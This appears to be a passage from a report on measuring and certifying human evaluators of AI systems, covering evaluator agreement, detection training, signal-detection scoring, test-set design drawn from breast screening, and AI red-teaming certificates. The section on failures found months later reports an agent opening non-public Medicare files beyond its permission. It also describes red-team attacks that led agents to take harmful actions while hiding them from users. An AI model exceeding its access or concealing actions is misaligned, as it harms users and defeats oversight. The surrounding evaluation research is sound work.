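Usability research shows how little evaluators' findings can overlap. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped test sessions for things that made the product hard to use, such as a misleading button. The evaluators reported 93 problems in total, but only 20% appeared on all four lists, and 46% appeared on just one. They agreed more about severe problems, but only 41% of those appeared on all four lists.

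The evaluators all watched the same recordings, so their lists differed because of what they noticed rather than how they probed. Evaluators who choose their own questions for a chatbot will also see different answers, so their lists may well overlap even less. Nearly half of the problems appeared on only one of the four lists, so a fifth evaluator would probably find problems the first four missed.

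This pattern is called the evaluator effect. *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies by Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen, found it among both novice and experienced evaluators, and with both simple and complex systems. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* reports that agreement between evaluators ranges from 5% to 65%. If agreement means the share of all listed problems that appear on both lists, the two evaluators in the capture–recapture example agreed on 5 out of 30, or 17%, which is within that range.

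Evaluators who miss few problems can still show low agreement, because some may report problems that aren't real and others may describe the same problem in different words. MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* notes that only one of the studies it reviewed defined when two reports described the same problem. Whether a product is hard to use is also more a matter of opinion than whether a dose is wrong. Evaluators looking for failures that others can confirm may agree more often, though we can't tell from the large red-teaming competitions how often.

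These results are still a reason not to judge evaluators by how closely their lists match a colleague's. Good evaluators can produce quite different lists, and lists can also match because two poor evaluators found only the obvious failures. MeasuringU adds that an evaluator who is strong overall won't necessarily find many problems in every interface. That is another reason for a certificate to name the kind of system it covers.

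### Failures that came to light months later

Two cases from 2026 show that even the company running an AI system may learn of a serious failure late. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files, and OpenAI learned of it in August. In July, Anthropic disclosed breaches that occurred during its evaluations from April onwards. Anthropic may have found the breaches some time before disclosing them, so these dates don't show how long it took to notice. But anyone who drew up a list of known failures in May or June would have left out both cases.

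Asking a chatbot questions would probably not have revealed either failure, because both involved an AI system's actions rather than its answers. A human evaluator could have tested for something similar by giving an agent an ordinary task in a simulated network, leaving some restricted files within reach, and checking whether it opened them. The evaluator would need to repeat the trial many times to catch something the agent does only occasionally.

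Such a test could have revealed a tendency to exceed permission, but not which real files an agent would open or when. It would also miss the failure if the agent behaved differently in the simulation. Other precautions require no insight into the model, such as checking before an evaluation starts whether the test environment is connected to outside systems, and removing permissions the agent doesn't need.

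Once an agent is deployed, people have to spot failures in records of its actions, and the main obstacle is the amount of material. Dziemian and colleagues say that these records are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Suppose that reviewers read a random 1% of an agent's actions and recognise every violation they see. They have a 1% chance of catching a violation that happens once and about a 40% chance of catching at least one of 50. More skill would not improve those figures, because these reviewers already make no mistakes. They would have to read more, or use software to select suspicious-looking actions.

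Users can't be relied on to notice failures either. In most scenarios of the second Gray Swan competition, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of the harmful action. Testers did this thousands of times. A patient can complain about a strange answer, but a user whose agent opened the wrong file without reporting it may see only that the task is finished.

Late discoveries also lower an evaluator's apparent hit rate. Someone who found 9 of the 10 failures known in June would drop from 90% to 60% if five more that existed during the test were discovered by August.

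## Which skills matter and whether they can be taught

An evaluator's hit rate shows how many failures they find, but not why they miss the others. One evaluator may not know the right dose of a drug, while another may know the doses but never ask the chatbot about children. If both scored 60% on an exam, their scores would not show that they need different training.

### Skills the work requires

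Suppose a hospital has a chatbot that advises patients on painkillers. It must warn anyone on a blood thinner to ask a doctor before taking ibuprofen, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. The chatbot nearly always gives the warning, but if the patient mentioned the blood thinner several messages earlier, it leaves the warning out about one time in 20.

An evaluator has to know that two drugs interact to notice that an AI system's answer about them is missing a warning. An examiner can test this kind of subject knowledge by having candidates mark a set of saved answers, some with the warning removed.

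A pharmacist would probably do well at that, but could still miss the failure in the live chatbot. They might test it as they would a trainee, by asking directly whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner, and get the right answer every time. It helps to know how language models tend to fail, for instance by losing track of earlier details, inventing references or agreeing with a user who insists on something false. To test this knowledge separately, an examiner could describe an unfamiliar chatbot to candidates, ask them where it will probably fail, and compare their predictions with failures others have confirmed.

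The evaluator also has to turn a suspicion into a test that can check it. For example, an evaluator who suspects that a chatbot loses track of earlier details could mention taking a blood thinner, move on to sleep or diet, and only then ask about a headache. Repeating the conversation with the blood thinner mentioned in the last message would show whether the delay matters. To examine this skill, a certifying body could plant a failure of this kind in a chatbot and give candidates 100 messages to find it.

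Even the right conversation will usually go well, because the chatbot fails only one time in 20. The evaluator would have to run it 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. After *n* independent trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. So 60 clean conversations rule out rates above about 5%, and it takes about 300 to rule out rates above 1%. Candidates could show that they understand this by planning how many conversations to run before claiming that a failure is rarer than one in 100.

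Judging severity means considering both how much harm a failure does and how often it happens. A chatbot might misspell a drug's name in one answer in ten and leave out a bleeding warning in one in 10,000. The missing warning could do far more harm, and it would still affect 100 answers in a million. Candidates could rank 20 confirmed failures by severity, and the examiner could compare their rankings with those of specialists. Because the specialists will disagree about some of the failures, judgments of severity are harder to score than whether a candidate spotted a wrong dose.

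After finding a failure, the evaluator has to write a report that lets other people reproduce it. The report needs the exact messages, the chatbot's version, the requirement it broke and how often the failure appeared. If the failure appears in one in 20 attempts, a developer who tries the conversation ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may dismiss a report that doesn't mention the rate. An examiner can test this skill by giving the report to someone who has never seen the failure and checking whether they can reproduce it.

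Evaluators should also know how sure to be about each finding. About 80% of the findings they call 80% certain should turn out to be real. An examiner can check this by asking for a probability with every verdict.

Researchers have studied several of these skills in a simpler task, judging whether a text or a face was made by a machine, so the results apply to finding failures only by analogy.

### Questions that expose a machine

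In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen examined what interrogators asked and which approaches were associated with correct verdicts. Most interrogators made small talk. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that they asked about daily activities, personal opinions and emotional experiences. Interrogators were right most often when they said something strange or tried a trick known to make chatbots abandon their instructions.

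Small talk probably did poorly because it has no wrong answers. A chatbot instructed to play an introverted young person can invent a weekend as easily as a real person can describe one, and the interrogator can't check either account. Interrogators also tended to take typing errors, gaps in knowledge and informal replies as signs of a human, but a language model can produce all of these on request. A strange remark is more useful because the interrogator has some idea how a person would react to it, and the chatbot's instructions are less likely to cover it.

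If an evaluator asks a medical chatbot to explain high blood pressure in general terms, almost any fluent answer will look fine. If the evaluator instead asks about the dose for a particular patient, they can look up the correct answer.

The strategy results are only correlations. The interrogators chose their own questions, so those who tried tricks may have known more about chatbots, and teaching the tricks to other people might help less. Developers can also block a trick once they know about it. The university students in the experiment did slightly better than the online participants, possibly because, as Dolan reports, they could ask each other about details of their campus. A pharmacist testing a medical chatbot has a similar advantage, which developers can't remove by blocking a trick.

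### What practised users notice

Knowing about chatbots has not helped people much in Turing tests. In the experiment by Rathi and colleagues, readers who often used language models were no more accurate than other readers, and *Inverse Turing Bench* reports no consistent benefit among Jones and Bergen's participants. However, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that people who used language models for writing were far more accurate than people who didn't.

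The researchers hired freelancers to read articles of fewer than 1,000 words. Half of the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half using matching headlines. For each article, the reader gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a paragraph of explanation. The readers had no training and never learned which of their verdicts were wrong.

Of the first five readers, one edited AI-written text every day and was almost perfect at telling AI articles from human ones. The other four either didn't use language models or didn't use them for writing, and they did little better than guessing. Russell's team then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the successful reader's, and all four did well. On the first 60 articles, these five experts recognised 93% of the AI articles on average and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. The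 non-experts recognised 57% and wrongly flagged about half of the human articles, yet were nearly as confident as the experts. Across all 300 articles, the experts' majority vote was wrong once.

Nine people is a very small sample, but the result is more convincing because the last four were recruited for their background and all had the skill. If one person in five has it, as in the first group, four people picked at random would all have it only about once in 600 tries. Background therefore did predict skill, but it is less clear which part of it mattered. The experts used language models for work such as editing and copywriting, and may already have been unusually careful readers.

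Differences in the kind of practice could explain why other studies found no benefit. Someone who edits AI text every day has to notice its recurring patterns to remove them, while someone who asks a chatbot for recipes has no reason to. An article also provides more evidence than a five-minute chat with a model prompted to use slang.

The non-experts took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and thought people were more likely than models to write grammatically. The experts knew which particular words the models overused, and that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do.

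The experts didn't need to notice false statements to identify AI-written articles, though. Russell and colleagues didn't investigate factual accuracy because it didn't seem to be an important clue for the experts. An expert could identify an article as AI-written and still overlook an invented statistic in it.

### Whether differences between people last

Some of the variation in skill between people doesn't seem to come from practice. Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026) describes the AI Face Test, which measures how well people tell AI-generated faces from real ones. It reports that the best predictor of success was a general ability to recognise objects, and that people performed consistently when they retook the test. Gauthier, one of the researchers, calls the ability a stable trait and says that neither intelligence nor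 training in technology helped.

Super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising human faces, have a similar advantage. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues found that 36 super-recognisers beat a typical sample by 15% at telling AI faces from real ones. They beat a motivated, higher-performing comparison group by only 7%, so part of their advantage may come from effort rather than talent.

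Different abilities may matter for text and for faces. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people with better nonverbal reasoning were better at detecting AI-written text, whereas intelligence didn't help Gauthier's participants with faces. A certifying body therefore couldn't safely use one aptitude test to choose people for both tasks.

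Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers seemed particularly effective at finding failures in 2022, but a single set of results isn't enough to determine whether they have a lasting advantage or were lucky. A certifying body could test for this by giving 100 evaluators comparable examinations in March and September. Suppose the group's average hit rate is 50% both times, and the ten best evaluators in March average 80%. If those ten average 52% in September, their March scores were mostly luck, but if they average 75%, they probably have a lasting advantage.

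### What feedback and short training achieve

Even a lasting difference may come from a correctable mistake. Milička and colleagues tested this with 254 Czech speakers, who each saw 17 pairs of passages about 100 words long. In each pair, a person had written one passage and GPT-4o had written the other as a continuation of the same source. Some participants, chosen at random, learned the right answer after every pair, while the rest learned their results only at the end.

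Participants with feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those without it. The 65.1% includes the early pairs, before participants had learned much. The team estimated that with feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial. By a rough calculation, accuracy would then rise from about 55% at the start to about 74% at the end, although actual scores rose unevenly.

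Feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Both groups were about equally confident on average, but people without feedback did worst when they gave the highest confidence rating, and were wrong more than half the time. People with feedback who gave the same rating were usually right. Several participants without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they never learned that their method didn't work. People without feedback also strongly tended to assume that a human had written the passage they found easier to read, and feedback weakened this tendency.

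In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave participants about five minutes of training. They saw AI faces with visible faults, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and practised on ten faces with feedback. Participants then judged new faces, either one at a time or in pairs of one real and one AI face.

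*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* found a much smaller gain. It randomly assigned 184 people to a short training session or to no training, and the trained group did 2.79 percentage points better.

| Experiment | What the score measures | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milička and colleagues, text | Pairs judged correctly | 55% | 65% |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary participants | AI faces recognised | 31% | 51% |
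| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | AI faces recognised | 41% | 64% |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary participants | Pairs judged correctly | 42% | 48% |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | Pairs judged correctly | 54% | 64% |

Ordinary participants scored 31% without training and 51% with it, which is only the level of guessing. Without training, they found the AI faces more convincing than the real ones, so the training mainly removed that tendency. Trained super-recognisers did clearly better than chance. After allowing for false alarms, the gain on single faces was about 0.8 standard deviations for ordinary participants and 1.2 for super-recognisers. On pairs, the gains were about 0.4 and 0.5. Gray and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' gains, so training didn't remove the super-recognisers' advantage. They recruited the trained and untrained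 participants separately instead of assigning them at random, which makes their comparison weaker than Milička's.

Other results are mixed. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites an experiment in which accuracy on faces was 48.2% without training and 59% after people had studied typical flaws. But Gray and colleagues describe another experiment in which three kinds of training made no significant difference.

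Training can also make people too suspicious. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, training helped people recognise AI faces but made them worse at recognising real ones. Suppose a course raised an evaluator's hit rate from 60% to 70% and their false-alarm rate from 4% to 8%. In 1,000 answers with 10 failures, the evaluator would find one more failure and raise about 40 more false alarms, but the course would look successful if its results included only the hit rate.

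None of these experiments trained people to find failures or to red-team a system. Milička's and Gray's teams tested people in the same session as the training, on output from the same model or image generator, so their results don't show whether the benefit would last for months or carry over to a newer system. The task in the Pakistan trial was closer to an evaluator's work. All the doctors in it had taken a course on AI, and planted errors still made their diagnoses worse. Without an untrained group for comparison, the trial can't show how much the course helped.

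A direct test would randomly assign evaluators to a course on finding failures or one of the same length on something else. Both groups would look for planted failures immediately and after six months, and would also be tested on a newer chatbot. If Milička's results are a guide, the course should include plenty of examples with immediate feedback. A lecture on typical failures might leave evaluators just as confident in their own mistaken rules.

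### From one field or task to another

Subject knowledge is clearly of limited use outside its own field, since a lawyer who can recognise a misused precedent won't necessarily notice a missing drug warning. It is harder to say whether an evaluator's other skills carry over to a new field. FindTheFlaws can't settle this, because its doctor and programmers were different people taking different tests. To measure transfer, researchers would have to test the same people in two fields they knew well.

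Skill at one task doesn't always carry over to a related one, even within a field. Milička and colleagues describe a study in which experienced teachers were slightly better than novices at recognising AI-written essays, but only when the essays were good. They didn't expect an AI to write badly, so they misjudged the weaker essays. Super-recognisers are better than other people at detecting AI faces in still images, but in a study cited by Gray and colleagues they were no better at detecting deepfake videos.

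Spotting and probing overlap, because someone who asks a revealing question still has to recognise the bad answer. A good probing score is therefore some evidence of skill at spotting, but skill at spotting is only weak evidence that someone would have thought of the question.

In the experiment by Rathi and colleagues, live interrogators and transcript readers were similarly accurate, but they were different people, so the result doesn't show that someone good at one task is good at the other. Readers agreed with the interrogators' verdicts 68% of the time when both groups came from the same student population, and 55% of the time in an earlier experiment where they didn't. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people with similar backgrounds have similar ideas about how humans and machines behave, and would ask similar questions. If so, a hospital that wants a second opinion on a transcript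 should look for a reader from a different background.

A certifying body could measure how closely spotting and probing are related by giving 60 evaluators a separate examination in each. If the two skills were unrelated, about 7 of the 20 best spotters would also be among the 20 best probers by chance. If 17 were in both groups, one examination might be enough.

### From one model to the next

Russell's experts offer a rare chance to follow the same people from one model to another. These are the shares of AI-written articles that each of them recognised:

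| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, told how to avoid detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

OpenAI released o1 while the experiments were under way. Four of the readers were good at detecting o1-Pro's articles, but Reader 3, who had made no mistakes with Claude, missed five out of six. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used both. Reader 2 relied heavily on words that OpenAI's models overuse. When the AI articles came from Claude, Reader 2 missed more of them and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles.

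All five readers would have scored well on an exam based on GPT-4o, and Reader 3's scores would have given no sign of the collapse. The majority vote still recognised 97% of the o1-Pro articles, because the readers looked at different things and rarely misjudged the same articles. A hospital therefore has reason to hire evaluators who work in different ways, as well as to retest them.

Written advice can go out of date in the same way. Russell and colleagues collected the experts' clues in a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o, which then recognised 80% of the o1-Pro articles as AI-written, up from 57% without it. But when they also gave the guidebook to o1-Pro and told it to avoid those clues, GPT-4o recognised only 3% of its articles, even with the guidebook. By majority vote, the experts still recognised all of them, so they evidently used clues that the guidebook had not helped o1-Pro to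 hide.

Synthetic images also generally become harder for people to detect as they grow more realistic and have fewer visible flaws, according to the review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*. Super-recognisers did better than chance at detecting faces generated by StyleGAN2, but in Gray's experiment, untrained super-recognisers could not reliably detect faces from its successor, StyleGAN3.

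Some of an evaluator's skills should last longer than these. A pharmacist's knowledge of dangerous doses, for example, will still apply when the next model comes out. Knowledge of how models tend to fail can go out of date, like Reader 3's knowledge of style. An evaluator who learned to look for invented references may keep looking for them after the developer has largely fixed the problem, and give too little attention to a new one.

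### General or narrow certificates

This evidence supports several narrow certificates better than one general one. People who were good at detecting machine output often knew a particular kind of output, and some of them did badly when it changed. The case for narrow certificates is weaker for finding failures, where researchers could still discover a broad ability that carries over from medicine to law. Until they do, a hospital that relied on a certificate earned by testing legal software would be taking a risk.

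Narrow certificates would be expensive, though. A body that tested spotting and probing separately in five subjects would need ten examinations, and would have to revise them as models changed. It could save money by examining everyone once on sampling, reporting and stating how sure they are, since these skills depend less on the subject or the model. Candidates would then take a practical examination in their own field and repeat it when a new generation of models came into use. The body could check whether two fields needed separate examinations by having some evaluators who knew both take the practical examination in each. If those who did well in one nearly always did well in the other, the body could combine the two.

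## How an examination could measure an evaluator

A practical examination for evaluators of medical chatbots could begin with 100 saved answers, 40 of them faulty. Pharmacists would create some of the faulty answers by changing a correct dose or deleting a warning, and take the rest from failures that other people had confirmed in real chatbots. They would check the 60 sound answers against a reference book. Candidates would mark each answer as sound or faulty, describe any fault and say how sure they were. The examiner wouldn't tell them how many failures to expect.

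Candidates might still find shortcuts. If every answer about blood thinners were faulty, they could do well by reporting anything that mentioned blood thinners. The examiner could prevent this by preparing a sound and a faulty version of each answer and giving each candidate only one of them.

A second part would test probing by giving candidates several live chatbots, some with planted failures and some without, and a limited number of messages for each. The chatbots without planted failures would show how often a candidate reports a failure that doesn't exist.

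### One candidate's score

Suppose a candidate reports 30 of the 40 faulty answers and 12 of the 60 sound ones. The hit rate is 30/40, or 75%, and the false-alarm rate is 12/60, or 20%. The candidate judged 78 of the 100 answers correctly, but that total is hard to interpret, since someone who reported nothing would get 60 right.

A high hit rate can come from skill or from a readiness to report almost anything. Signal detection theory, which also provided the *d*′ scores for people and GPT models, separates the two. It assumes that each answer makes the evaluator suspicious to some degree, and that the evaluator reports any answer that passes a personal threshold. Faulty answers arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound answers arouse more than some faulty ones.

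If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the two rates show where the threshold lies. This candidate reported 20% of the sound answers, so the threshold is 0.842 standard deviations above the average for sound answers. The candidate reported 75% of the faulty ones, so it is also 0.674 standard deviations below the average for faulty answers. The distance between the two averages is the candidate's sensitivity:

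*d*′ = *z*(0.75) − *z*(0.20) = 0.674 − (−0.842) ≈ 1.52.

Here *z* converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion below it. A second number, *c*, measures the tendency to say "failure":

*c* = −½ [*z*(0.75) + *z*(0.20)] ≈ 0.08.

Zero is neutral, a positive number means that the evaluator is reluctant to report, and a negative one means that the evaluator reports readily. Two other candidates could have almost the same sensitivity and very different results:

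| Candidate | Hits out of 40 | False alarms out of 60 | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 18 | 3 | 1.52 | 0.89 |
| The candidate above | 30 | 12 | 1.52 | 0.08 |
| Ready to report | 36 | 24 | 1.53 | −0.51 |

An examination that counted only hits would give the third candidate twice the first's score, although they are about equally good at telling faulty answers from sound ones. A hospital might still prefer the third for a chatbot that advises on dangerous drugs, or the first if checking each report takes a specialist an hour. It could also ask the reluctant candidate to report smaller suspicions, which is probably easier than teaching someone to recognise failures that look fine to them.

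The theory fits less well when a candidate misses failures through ignorance. If the candidate above missed ten answers because they had never heard of a particular drug interaction, those answers would not have seemed suspicious, and lowering the threshold would mainly produce more false alarms. The examiner would need to look at both the scores and which answers the candidate missed.

### How many items an examination needs

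Forty faulty answers give only a rough measure of the hit rate. A candidate who found 30 of them could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 60% to 86%, at 95% confidence. The false-alarm rate, measured on the 60 sound answers, could be anywhere from about 12% to 32%. The examiner would need nearly 300 faulty answers to measure the hit rate to within 5 percentage points either way. At ten minutes each, those alone would take a candidate about 48 hours.

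This uncertainty matters most near the pass mark. Suppose candidates must find 28 of the 40 failures. Someone with a true hit rate of 60% would pass about 13% of the time, and someone with a true rate of 80% would fail about 4% of the time. If the weaker candidate could take three different versions of the examination, they would have a 34% chance of passing at least once. A certificate should therefore state how many attempts its holder needed, or the certifying body should combine the results of all attempts.

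A hospital that examines many candidates and hires the top scorer has a similar problem. If 20 candidates all had a true hit rate of 60%, the top scorer would get about 75% by luck. *Noisy but Valid* warns of the same mistake with machine judges and recommends using one set of items to choose the judge and another to measure its error rates.

### Correcting a report for the evaluator's errors

The error rates that explained the hospital's two conflicting reports can also turn a single report into an estimated failure rate. If *r* is the true failure rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the evaluator will report a share *q* of all answers:

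*q* = *hr* + *f*(1 − *r*), so *r* = (*q* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

Suppose the candidate from the examination reads 1,000 answers from the hospital's chatbot and reports 310 as faulty. The estimated failure rate is (0.31 − 0.20) / (0.75 − 0.20), or 20%. That means about 200 of the answers are faulty, and the candidate's 310 reports include about 150 of them and about 160 false alarms.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how accurately the examination measures the evaluator's hit rate and false-alarm rate. If the true hit rate were 60%, the same report would imply a failure rate of 28%, and if it were 86%, a rate of 17%. Errors in the false-alarm rate affect the estimate more. If the true false-alarm rate were 12%, the report would imply that 30% of answers were faulty, and if it were 32%, false alarms alone could account for everything the evaluator reported. To measure the false-alarm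 rate precisely enough for this purpose, an examination needs many more than 60 sound answers.

*Noisy but Valid* uses the same relationship to set a pass mark for the system under test. Suppose the hospital will accept a chatbot only if fewer than 10% of its answers are faulty. From a chatbot exactly at that limit, this evaluator would report 0.20 + 0.55 × 0.10, or 25.5%, of the answers. The pass mark has to be lower than that to allow for chance, both in the 1,000 answers and in the examination that measured the evaluator. If *α* is the hospital's limit and *α*′ the 25.5%, the pass mark is

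*α*′ − 1.645 √[*α*′(1 − *α*′)/*n* + *α*²*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*<sub>faulty</sub> + (1 − *α*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*<sub>sound</sub>],

where *n* is the number of chatbot answers and the other two numbers count the items in the examination. The factor 1.645 keeps the chance of accepting a chatbot at the limit to about 5%.

With 1,000 chatbot answers and the 100-item examination, the pass mark is 17.4%. But this evaluator would wrongly report about 20% of a flawless chatbot's answers, so even a flawless chatbot would usually fail. With ten times as many examination items, the pass mark would rise to 22.2%, and a flawless chatbot would normally pass. About 90% of the uncertainty with the 100-item examination comes from measuring the false-alarm rate on only 60 sound answers.

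The paper also works out when an imperfect judge is worth using. In its method, the items with known answers come from the system under test, so the testers could ignore the judge and count the failures among those items. Suppose the chatbot fails on 5% of answers and the limit is 10%. By the paper's formula, a judge with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2% would improve the test. A judge with rates of 90% and 5% would not, so even a very large number of its verdicts can be less useful than a small number of carefully checked answers.

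In its experiments, tests that used estimates of the judge's error rates always did worse than an ideal test that used the exact rates. The method also handles only pass-or-fail verdicts, and its approximations become less accurate when failures are very rare.

### Mammogram readers

Breast-screening staff do work like an evaluator's. They look through mostly normal X-rays for the few that show cancer, and often nobody learns of a mistake for years. According to *Look how far we have come*, richer countries find about 8 to 15 cancers in every 1,000 women screened, and it can take several years to collect enough results to judge one staff member. Test sets with known answers provide a result much sooner.

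In the UK, all breast-screening readers must take a test called PERFORMS. Each set has 60 difficult cases, and readers get two sets a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*). The organisers choose the cases with a panel of experienced radiologists and use biopsy results to mark where each cancer was. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* reports that an expert rechecked the locations of all 328 malignant lesions in a collection of these cases in 2023. Few examiners of AI evaluators would have an answer key this good.

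Readers' test scores are related to their performance at work, but too weakly to predict much about any one reader. *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2021) compared the cancers that 536 readers missed on the PERFORMS test with those they missed at work. Two people read each mammogram in England, so the team could count cancers that the first reader missed and the second found. The correlation was 0.228, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both measures followed bell curves, about 18% of the worst tenth of readers on the test would also be in the worst tenth at work, compared with 10% by chance.

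A correlation of 0.228 is too weak to support the team's conclusion that the test accurately reflects performance at work. The true relationship may be stronger than that, however, because chance affects both measures. A reader who examines 1,500 women a year as first reader would see only about 12 to 22 cancers, so one or two unlucky cases could considerably change that reader's result at work.

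The test does seem to identify a weaker group. Another comparison covered 452 English readers. In their regular work, those whose test scores had fallen far below their colleagues' found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, while the others found 7.9. Both groups called back about the same share of women for further checks. The difference in cancers found would be worth acting on in a national programme, but it wouldn't justify dismissing a reader over one bad test.

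PERFORMS may measure how well readers detect cancers better than it measures how often they raise false alarms. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?*, found that readers who detected many cancers at work had higher test scores than readers who detected few and called back many women, even if the first group also called back many women. Readers know that a callback in a test harms no one, so some may call back more freely than they do at work. An evaluator could likewise report failures more freely in an examination, where a false alarm doesn't waste a developer's time.

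An Australian study shows why the examiner needs both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) followed 41 readers for two years before and two years after their first test set. The 28 who went on to find more cancers had a median hit rate of 92.5% on the test and a median false-alarm rate of 33.5%. For the 13 who found fewer, the medians were 85% and 17%. Those figures give *d*′ values of about 1.9 and 2.0, so the groups seem to have been about equally good at telling cancers from normal cases. They differed mainly in how readily they said "cancer". Rewarding evaluators only for the failures they find might therefore increase false alarms without improving skill.

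Low scorers on these tests can get help instead of losing their jobs. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* describes PERFECTS, a similar test that radiologists in England's lung-screening programme must take every year. Those moderately below the average may have their next result monitored, and those far below it may have to retake the test and discuss their work with a senior colleague. Comparing radiologists with the average identifies those who are much worse than their colleagues, but if almost every radiologist missed the same kind of cancer, nobody would stand out. A new profession such as AI evaluation can't assume that its average member is good enough.

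Ranking evaluators would also miss most ordinary variation. Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025), in *Breast imaging readers’ performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, identified 2.7% of participants in an international screening trial as having extremely low cancer detection. They concluded that programmes should have two people read each mammogram rather than rely on one tested reader, even though the field has tested readers for decades.

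### Airport screeners and fingerprint examiners

Airport security software can add a fictional gun or knife to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software reveals that the weapon was fictional. Screeners therefore take the test during ordinary work, without knowing which bags are part of it, so they have less chance than someone sitting an examination to behave differently from usual.

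A hospital could do something similar by planting failures among the answers that an evaluator reads each week. If one answer in 50 had a planted failure, an evaluator who read 1,000 answers a week would see 40 planted failures in two weeks, as many as in the examination. The hospital would have to remove the planted failures before it estimated the chatbot's failure rate or sent a report to the developer.

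Projected images test screeners during their normal work, but it is hard to check whether the scores predict how well they find real weapons. Most screeners see very few real weapons, and the ones they miss may never be discovered. Someone can carry a dummy weapon through the checkpoint, but that takes much more effort than projecting an image, so each screener would face few such tests. The projected images could also be easier to recognise than a weapon that somebody has tried to hide.

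Fingerprint examiners decide whether a mark from a crime scene came from a particular person. People who set a test can make the marks themselves, so they know the right answers. In real cases, a confession or other evidence sometimes shows whether the examiner was right, but a conviction may itself depend on the examiner's conclusion, so it is hard to compare test scores with accuracy at work. A good score is strong evidence of accuracy only on marks of similar quality to those in the test, and only if the examiner takes the same care when nobody is testing them.

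Fingerprint examiners can also call a comparison inconclusive, and an evaluator may want to do the same. Suppose an evaluator reports 24 of 40 faulty answers, passes 6 as sound and can't decide about 10. Counting the undecided answers as misses gives a hit rate of 60%, and leaving them out gives 80%. Leaving them out would reward people for avoiding hard cases. It would be better to report all three counts, because a hospital can send an undecided answer to a specialist but won't know to do that with a missed fault.

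### Certificates that testers can earn now

People who test AI can already earn certificates. Two of them show how much the examinations differ.

OffSec, a cybersecurity training company, offers the OffSec AI Red Teamer certificate, or OSAI. OffSec (2026) announced it in June as a way for professionals to demonstrate "hands-on mastery" of attacking AI systems. According to the exam guide, candidates have 24 hours to break into a simulated company network and another 24 to submit a report. Eight of the network's ten machines carry points. Five of those involve AI weaknesses and are worth 15 points each, and the other three cover conventional security. The pass mark is 75 out of 100, so a candidate could miss one AI target and one conventional target and still pass.

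The exam tests probing, because candidates have to find and exploit weaknesses themselves. It also tests reporting, since OffSec can withhold points if a competent reader couldn't repeat the attack from the report. But the two machines without planted weaknesses carry no points, so a candidate who wrongly suspects them loses only time. OffSec also encourages candidates to use AI throughout and warns that the exam will be extremely hard without it. That may be realistic, but the result then measures a person working with a particular AI tool. The same person might do much worse at a hospital that doesn't let evaluators send its data to outside models.

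The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) offers a certificate in AI testing (CT-AI). Its topics include machine learning, data quality and the testing of language models, and ISTQB says that holders should be able to design and carry out tests of machine-learning systems. ISTQB's *CT-AI Version 2.0* adds that the latest syllabus covers red teaming. But the exam has 40 multiple-choice questions, to be answered in an hour. It can show that someone knows what red teaming is, but it doesn't require candidates to find a failure in a working system.

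| | OffSec's OSAI | ISTQB's CT-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 24-hour practical attack and a written report | 40 multiple-choice questions in 60 minutes |
| Main subject | Security weaknesses in AI systems and their surroundings | Principles and methods of testing AI |
| Pass mark | 75 of 100 points | 29 of 44 points |
| Measures a hit rate | Partly, on eight scored targets | No |
| Measures a false-alarm rate | No | No |
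| Published evidence that scores predict later work | None on the exam pages | None on the exam pages |

Neither organisation justifies its pass mark on its exam pages. ISTQB's *Exam Structures & Rules tables* (2026) set a pass mark of 65% of the points for every exam listed, including those on AI testing, car software and gambling machines. A single pass mark is easy to administer, but it would be a coincidence if 65% were the threshold for competence in all those subjects. OSAI is too new to have a long record, since OffSec opened the first exam dates in July 2026.

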